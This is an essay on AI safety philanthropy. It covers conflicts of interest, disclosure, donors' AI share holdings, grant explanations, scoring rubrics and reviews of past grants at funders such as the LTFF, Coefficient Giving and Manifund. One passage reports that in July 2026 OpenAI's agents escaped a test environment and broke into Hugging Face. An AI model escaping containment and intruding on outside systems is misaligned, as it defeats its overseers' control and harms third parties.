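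The 2022 policy gives a nearly identical case as an example. The manager reports a conflict and steps aside, and the chair considers other grantmakers who know the subject, but they are too busy or have poor judgement. EA Funds then discusses the conflict carefully, perhaps with its executive director or trustees, and may make the grant anyway. The applicant could get the money under either policy, but under the later one donors might never learn of the tie.

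Invented scores on the LTFF's scale, which runs from −5 to +5 with a threshold of 2.5, can illustrate the uses and limits of recusal. The housemate gives the application 5, and two colleagues who don't know the subject give it 2 and 1.

- If all three scores count equally, the average is 2.67 and the fund approves the grant.
- If the housemate's score counts half, the average is 2.2 and the fund rejects it.
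- If the housemate steps aside and says nothing, the average is 1.5 and the fund rejects it.
- If the housemate steps aside but gives a glowing reference, and both colleagues raise their scores to 3, the average is 3 and the fund approves it.

In the last case, two people without a conflict approve the grant, but the housemate's opinion still determines the outcome. Recusal makes a real difference only if the colleagues also learn about the applicant from someone else.

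### Rules at other funders

Open Philanthropy used to disclose its staff's ties to grantees in its public write-ups of grants. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped in August 2017 because it had come to think that some disclosures needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the case for a grant.

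Larks trusted Open Philanthropy's work less as a result, because any grant might have an undisclosed tie behind it. Larks also compared Open Philanthropy to a private company, because it mainly advised a few donors who could ask for the details, and the LTFF to a public company, because its donors depended on what it published. This is a good reason for the LTFF to disclose more to its donors, but it doesn't help rejected applicants, who can't ask either funder for the details.

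Outsiders now have even less chance of spotting ties themselves. Since 2023, most of Open Philanthropy's pages on grants to individuals have left out the recipient's name, according to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*.

Coefficient Giving's current *Conflict of Interest Policy* relies on disclosure inside the organisation. Staff who investigate grants must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that overlap with their grantmaking, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or requiring full recusal. The choice depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available, so the housemate problem could arise too. But a large organisation with its own lawyers can more easily have someone else judge the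 conflict, much as Hobbs proposed.

The current policy also discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees. The earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, does not include that advice. It does give examples of conflicts that the current policy omits, including a grant to an investigator's friend or romantic partner.

EA Funds has been less open about its policy. In 2023 Kaufman noted that its website repeatedly mentioned a conflict-of-interest policy without linking to one, and pointed to the interim version in Vollmer's comment. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) announced it without setting out a conflict rule. The fund's head works full-time, which weakens the old argument that managers have no time to check a colleague's judgement. But the grantmaking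 team will at first be just the head and one associate, so if one steps aside, only the other is left.

The launch FAQ for Lightcone Commons contains no conflict rule either. Evaluators can recommend anyone, including people who never applied, as long as they do basic checks for fraud. They can also use pseudonyms, which would make their ties to applicants hard for funders to spot. The platform encourages evaluators to criticise one another's recommendations, but that works best when they know about such ties.

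When the LTFF arranged to spend money through the platform, Habryka was on both sides, as an LTFF manager and as head of Lightcone. Lightcone waived its fees, which would have come to about $100,000 on a planned $2 million. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* welcomed the waiver but was more concerned that, in such a small field, many grants would go to friends and former colleagues of the people choosing the recipients. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

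SFF's evaluators seem to have stepped aside for close ties in 2021, judging by Zvi Mowshowitz's advice to applicants not to get too close to them. Other programmes are looser. *COI policies for grantmakers* (Wise, 2023) quotes an unnamed one that lets grantmakers propose grants to friends, employees and even themselves, subject to closer screening, with romantic partners as the main exception. Wise would have grantmakers declare ties to friends and housemates without stepping aside, much as the LTFF's draft did for housemates. For closer ties, Wise wants the programme to tell the applicant that someone else will decide all their future applications, so that nobody stays in a relationship for the sake of a grant.

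Strict rules on conflicts of interest can leave good projects unfunded, as ACX Grants shows. This programme, run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports AI safety among many other causes. It received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons it couldn't fund some good ideas, along with a shortage of money and the difficulty of evaluating them. It doesn't give a number for each reason, so we don't know how many good ideas went unfunded because of conflicts. One grantee had long been an evaluator for the programme, so an outside funder helped to pay for the grant, and the public list of results explained why. This gave the public the disclosure that Habryka wanted, and involved a second funder with a reason to check the project.

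### Shares in AI companies

A donor or grantmaker who owns shares in an AI company may have a stake in what an applicant finds, even with no tie to the applicant. Rules about friends and housemates don't cover this. Under CEA's draft rule, a manager with a large stake in an AI company could not have proposed a grant to that company, but could have voted on a grant to someone testing its models for dangerous behaviour.

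Coefficient Giving defines conflicts more broadly, as any clash between private interests and official duties, and bans staff from trading shares on a restricted list. The ban keeps staff from profiting from inside information, but anyone who already holds the shares still gains when the company does well. The policy also covers only staff, not the donors whose money they give away.

The donors' shares are becoming more important because of the fortunes made at Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two companies' planned stock market listings would produce $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. The estimate covers the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion. If 1% of that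 went to AI safety, it would nearly match the roughly $400 million Coefficient Giving gave the field in 2025. The money is far from certain, since it depends on share prices, and the Anthropic founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth are not legally binding.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) shows how much outside scrutiny already depends on philanthropy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. TNW warned that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI companies when it was needed most. That would be true if a safety disaster caused the fall, but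 less so if customers lost interest in AI.

The Redwood case doesn't show that anyone's shares affected the investigation. The concern is mainly about future donors, because most of Coefficient Giving's money so far came from a Facebook fortune, although that fortune may now depend on AI too.

A critic on the EA Forum argued that those donors could influence research without asking for a particular result. People who made their money at Anthropic share colleagues, sources of information and an interest in the company's success, so they may favor research that helps Anthropic over groups that want governments to restrain it. The critic compared this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute will find it harder to report that a drug doesn't work.

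Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and described Anthropic's donors as a bunch of individuals. The critic accepted that these donors would differ, and that some might fund groups close to the campaign to pause AI development. Open Philanthropy's record of funding people who disagreed with it also suggests that a donor's views need not decide every grant. But donors who disagree on much else can still, on average, avoid funding people who threaten the value of their shares.

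The critic predicted that, if the worry is justified, within five years money from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than average. The critic would admit being wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and grantees' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. Slow growth among groups calling for limits would be weak evidence by itself, because US law already bars private foundations from funding election campaigns and restricts their support for lobbying.

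A pledge to give shares away reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Donors who have pledged 80% of their shares bear only a fifth of any loss themselves. The rest would come out of the causes they want to support, so they also have an unselfish reason to want the company to do well.

Donors can't easily step aside from decisions about their own money. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could sell them before making grants, or let someone with no stake in the company choose the grants, though an adviser who hopes to keep the donor as a client may still avoid choices the donor would dislike. Disclosure is simpler. Researchers who assess an AI company could name their main donors and any large holdings those donors have in the company or its rivals, as medical researchers commonly disclose funding from drug companies.

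## Do funders explain their grants and check what came of them?

When a grantmaker declares a friendship with an applicant, donors know the decision might be biased. To judge whether it was a good decision, they need the funder's reasons and, later, the grant's results. The LTFF has tried several ways of explaining its grants since it opened in 2017, but has mostly left it to others to check the results.

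### From one paragraph to long reports, and back

In July 2018 Evan Gaensbauer, a member of the EA community, complained on the EA Forum about the LTFF and its sister fund for building that community. Each had made a single grant since early 2017, one of about $14,000 and the other of about $83,000, while some $1.6 million in donations was unspent. CEA had promised updates within weeks, and later by July, but none had appeared. Gaensbauer urged people to stop donating until the funds had a better plan. Busy day jobs couldn't fully explain the lack of updates, because two other EA Funds, also run by Open Philanthropy staff, were making grants and reporting on them.

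Nick Beckstead, who managed both funds, replied that he had just recommended grants that would use up the money. He said he had put his grantmaking at Open Philanthropy first because Open Philanthropy had more to spend, and he agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better. In April he had told donors that he couldn't vet small new projects properly and rarely considered one without a strong recommendation from a source he trusted. But the LTFF's website still described him as likely to keep funding newer organisations, and he now regretted that wording.

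The grants went to five well-known organisations. An anonymous reader complained that Beckstead had justified more than $1 million with one paragraph and four bullet points. CEA had started looking for his successors in May, before Gaensbauer's post, so the complaint did not cause the change of managers.

The new managers explained far more. In April 2019 they recommended grants worth $923,150, and the manager who most favoured each grant wrote up the reasons. Oliver Habryka tried to give his real reasons even when others would have been easier to defend. He backed Alex Turner, a PhD student, because he liked how Turner worked and researchers he trusted were enthusiastic, though he doubted that Turner's line of research would solve the central problems of AI alignment. He also backed a plan to give maths olympiad medallists copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction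 novel that teaches scientific thinking. He disclosed that he didn't know the organiser and had received no strong endorsement. Another manager justified three research grants partly by how much the manager had learned from talking to the recipients, one of whom had co-founded a company with the manager.

Readers attacked several of these grants. One commenter, worried that the remarks were becoming personal, asked critics to name a rule that would have prevented each mistake, such as not paying to print books that no professional had edited. Another compared the critics to a parent who answers a grown child's rare phone call by complaining that the child never calls. The comparison has some merit, because a fund that admits its doubts about a grant gives critics more to quote than one that lists only the amount. But without the write-ups, nobody outside the fund could have known that one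 grant was based on a manager's conversations with a former business partner.

The long reports soon became shorter. Habryka (2020), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, gave only brief reasons for 15 grants worth $471,000 because the managers had run out of time, and planned to add fuller ones within weeks. Many of the brief reasons were testimonials. He said he recommended one $10,000 grant mostly on referrals. For another researcher, he also pointed to public posts that leading people in the field had commented on. Readers could check the posts but not the private testimonials. Even the bare list was of some use, because within a day a reader spotted a wrong amount and a wrong project description, which staff corrected.

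Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair in 2021, stopped requiring detailed reports because applications were overwhelming the managers. A database of grants replaced the reports. She also ended the rule that every grant had to be made public, and she thought this change brought in good applicants who would otherwise have stayed away. She saw a trade-off between adding to the community's shared knowledge and making more good grants, and preferred the latter. She had hoped that managers would keep publishing their reasons voluntarily, but wrote that in hindsight it was obvious they wouldn't without her encouragement.

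Her choice makes sense if an hour of writing takes an hour away from evaluation and doesn't improve later grants. The second assumption is doubtful, because outsiders can catch mistakes only when they know the reasoning.

Some donors said the change made them less willing to give. One suggested publishing totals by type, such as $100,000 for individuals' mental health, without names. The interim head of EA Funds replied that it referred private grants to private funders, so that ordinary donors weren't paying for projects they couldn't see. He added that the funds mostly suited people who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement. Another commenter pointed out that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, recommended the funds to "most people". Most people can't assess the managers, especially from a database that doesn't give reasons for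 the grants.

The LTFF published further payout reports for 2022–2023 and 2024. But by the summer of 2026 it hadn't posted one in a long time, according to a bulletin on AI safety funders, which had to estimate how much the fund was giving.

According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the LTFF's successor will be "transparent by default" and publish quarterly reports that include private grants in the totals, much as the donor had suggested. It has promised the first report before the end of 2026. The fund will also explain a representative selection of its grants, but its staff will choose the selection, so readers may not see the reasons for its weakest grants. Explaining a random sample instead would solve that with no extra work.

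### Manifund's open records

Manifund shows who made each regrant, how much they gave, and why. The reasons can be thin. One regrantor explained a $50,000 grant to Lightcone Infrastructure by saying that its main projects all seemed very valuable and that there should be more AI safety events and better public discussion. Still, readers can see who made the decision and compare it with that person's other grants.

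In August 2026 Manifund also launched Trace, a public database that draws on many funders' records. *Announcing Trace* says it covers $2.8 billion, more than 4,500 grants and over 700 funders, going back to 2003. Manifund cautions that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels, and that the totals for funders that don't report their donations are guesses. Trace makes it much easier to see who funds whom, but it can't supply reasons that a funder never published.

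Official records also have large gaps. Manifund noticed that Coefficient Giving's public database left out a $160 million grant, announced in July 2026, to an organisation called Resolution. The grant equals about 40% of Coefficient Giving's estimated AI safety giving in 2025.

### Should funders score applications against written criteria?

Jason Green-Lowe made the most detailed case for formal rules in June 2025. He had led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had just stopped work because it could no longer pay its staff. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF and a Swiss funder, Macroscopic Ventures, had refused it money, and evaluators at SFF had passed it over too. He therefore had a strong interest in finding fault with their methods, and he did not hide it.

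Green-Lowe looked up the AI safety grant staff of all five funders on LinkedIn and in their official biographies. He found a former fundraiser and a handful of people who had worked at ordinary charities, but nobody who had made grants outside EA. Online profiles can omit jobs, but he sent the funders a draft a week before publication, and the corrections he received didn't change the finding. Longview's nuclear programme did employ someone who had spent a decade making grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a large traditional foundation.

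He also published the refusals. Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill, thought its lobbying record too weak, and said it had an "especially high bar" for advocacy groups. It didn't say what that bar was or how far short the group fell. Longview wrote that it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could pay for. The LTFF sent a form letter. One SFF evaluator judged the group mainly by its reputation, admitting to not being a Washington insider and to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

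Open Philanthropy's email gave applicants reasons, but they couldn't tell what would have changed the answer. The LTFF might have refused an application for reasons other than merit. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's head explained that unusual grants, including some for work close to policy and advocacy, created legal and reputational risks for CEA, and that over time he had adjusted what he would consider. Applicants can't learn from a form letter whether such risks were why they were refused.

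Green-Lowe wants AI safety funders to write scoring rubrics like those he used in five years of running grant rounds for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. His employer published the criteria in advance. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had pledged, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and everyone saw the results. Green-Lowe would let AI safety funders overrule the total score if they explained why. He put the cost at about half a per cent of the money granted, or at least $600,000 a year for a funder as large as Open Philanthropy.

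One grantmaker objected that applicants would game fixed targets. For example, if a funder counted meetings with congressional staff, advocates would book many pointless ones. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that restaurants don't corrupt hygiene inspections by washing more dishes. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because clean dishes are most of what a hygiene inspector wants, whereas a funder wants meetings only for their possible effect on the risk from AI.

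An LTFF manager had once suggested measuring that effect in "micro-dooms" averted per dollar. A micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a project that cut the risk by 0.01% would avert 100 of them. The manager later concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders had to rely mostly on qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe answered that if grantmakers can't estimate a project's value to within a factor of ten, they don't know enough to choose between projects, and might as well fund every plausible one in the most effective category, which he thinks is advocacy. But picking the most effective category requires the same kind of estimate that he supposes grantmakers can't make.

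Funders can also rank projects without measuring them. In a discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a manager described comparing each application with a grant that was only just worth making. For an application that cost three times as much, the manager asked whether it was better than three such grants. This avoids estimating micro-dooms, but applicants still can't see which grant the manager used or why the comparison came out as it did.

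Another LTFF manager dismissed the whole idea, doubting that "a single functional fund in the world" had formal criteria. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Green-Lowe linked to scoring rubrics from several working foundations, and US federal law required the one he had used for homelessness services. The manager may have meant that no fund with such criteria picks good grants, and the rubrics are weaker evidence against that. Green-Lowe himself complained that one foundation, Ability Central, gave five times as many points for having people with disabilities in charge as for showing that a project was needed. He could make that complaint only because the weights were public, which is his best argument for publishing them. His quotations from larger foundations, including the Gates Foundation, support clear goals agreed in advance but don't mention points.

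Scores don't remove favouritism either. The Swedish reviewers described earlier rated competence on a fixed scale and still favoured applicants with ties to the committee. Scoring each criterion separately would at least show which ones the favouritism affected, which the LTFF's single score from −5 to +5 could not.

AI safety funders have taken some steps toward using explicit criteria. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, where some former LTFF managers now make grants, lists criteria without weights in *Our grantmaking process*. One is "information value", meaning what a grant could teach funders even if it fails. *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) describes an AI tool that evaluates applications on chosen points, such as the project leaders' expertise. SFF added a seven-item checklist, which its AI tools used to suggest improvements to evaluators' notes. Lightcone Commons plans to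 rebuild those tools and give evaluators more freedom.

Rubrics suit some grants better than others. A funder can say in advance what it expects from a lobbying group with a $2 million budget, but it would find it much harder to write a rubric for a graduate who wants six months to look for a research question. It could still score the graduate's past work and references separately.

### What became of the grants

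Criteria for choosing grants are useful only if they pick out grants that turn out well, so someone has to check the results. Green-Lowe doubts that grantmakers in AI governance can learn from experience as malaria charities do. A malaria charity can count cases, but grantmakers may never know whether a policy paper helped to prevent an AI catastrophe. His proposed rubrics have the same weakness, because nobody knows which of their criteria predict success.

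In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere tried to check whether grantees from the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds did what they set out to do. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient and compared what he found with what one might have hoped for.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
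| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Failed | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. Leaving out the six that Sempere couldn't judge, the figure is 11 of 17 (65%). Sempere gave a success rate of 30% to 40%, lower than either figure, and did not explain how he got it. He also skipped five grants, worth $195,000, because he thought he had conflicts of interest. Across all 28 grants, the success rate could be anywhere from 39%, if every grant he skipped or couldn't judge failed, to 79%, if they all succeeded.

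The searches were deliberately brief, and finding little online turned out to be a poor sign that a grant had failed. When Sempere followed up on some of the grantees with few online traces, he found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The evidence he did have was often indirect. He rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as better than expected because average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, but he couldn't tell whether the viewers went on to become researchers or donors. For a community centre in Moscow, he relied largely on the organiser's own account.

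He also noticed that people with experience of the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. That supports considering applicants' track records, but he did not compare grantees the managers knew with those they didn't.

Sempere showed his individual verdicts to some of the fund's managers but did not publish them. He thought that most grantees had taken reasonable risks and that a bad public review, which might be mistaken, could hurt them badly. That is a fair reason to protect individuals, but withholding the verdicts means outsiders can't check them. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a review like his.

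Funders' own reviews tend to start from their successes. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson chose three grants he thought excellent, while calling his views "low-confidence hot takes". He had recently joined Manifund, which was raising money for its next round. His main example was the research group Timaeus, which received $143,200 from four regrantors in 2023. One of the regrantors had mentored its founder and so knew things about him that donors did not. Timaeus later published many papers and raised $500,000 from SFF. Richardson thought it would probably have raised the later money without Manifund, so he credited Manifund mainly with helping the work start several months sooner.

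Another of his three examples was an annual survey of AI safety research, which received $9,000 from two regrantors. It was published as planned but got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the year before, and one of the regrantors was less impressed with the grant than Richardson was. His praise of the other grants is more believable because he reported this.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* returned to Timaeus, which had since merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund argued that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove that a programme is worthwhile. This is true if the successes are worth more than all the grants cost and wouldn't have happened without them. The $160 million grant shows that Coefficient Giving also thought highly of the group, but it doesn't establish either point.

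### How many grants would a fair test need?

Suppose a fund wants to know whether grants to people its managers knew succeed more often than grants to strangers, and the true rates are 50% and 35%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. The standard formula gives the number of grants needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167

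The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The fund needs 334 grants in total. If it could judge only 17 of every 23, as Sempere could, it would need about 452, or 226 in each group. If his 17 grants had been split evenly between friends and strangers, only a gap of nearly 50 percentage points would have been distinguishable from chance.

The LTFF made more than 820 grants before it closed, which would be enough for this comparison provided that enough of the recipients were strangers to the grantmakers. Someone would have to review hundreds of old grants, ideally without knowing which recipients were the grantmakers' friends. The fairer comparison described earlier, between grants that barely passed the bar, would include fewer grants.

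Hits-based giving creates a further problem, because the success rate may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose that half of the grants to friends succeed and each success is worth 1 unit. Only 35% of the grants to strangers succeed, but one grant in 100 also produces a breakthrough worth 100 units. Grants to strangers are then worth 1.35 units on average and grants to friends only 0.5, despite the friends' higher success rate. Yet a sample of 167 grants to strangers has a 19% chance of containing no breakthrough, and an evaluator with such a sample would conclude that the fund should favour friends. If friends are the ones who produce the breakthroughs, the same arithmetic favours them.

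Judging a fund by its results is even harder when breakthroughs are rarer. If only one grant in 1,000 produces a breakthrough, a fund that makes 820 grants has a 44% chance of funding none. The Transformative AI Fund is also counting on an occasional "home run", so its first few years of results will probably be very weak evidence of how well its staff choose grants.

Funders can test some of their judgement sooner by writing down what they expect. Longview attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends, and Coefficient Giving's staff make forecasts too. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes a public platform where people review applications and build a visible record, which might earn them a budget of their own. This could let people unknown to existing funders show good judgement. Within a year or two, such records could show who is good at predicting whether a researcher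 will finish a project, though someone good at that may still miss the one grant in 1,000 that matters most.
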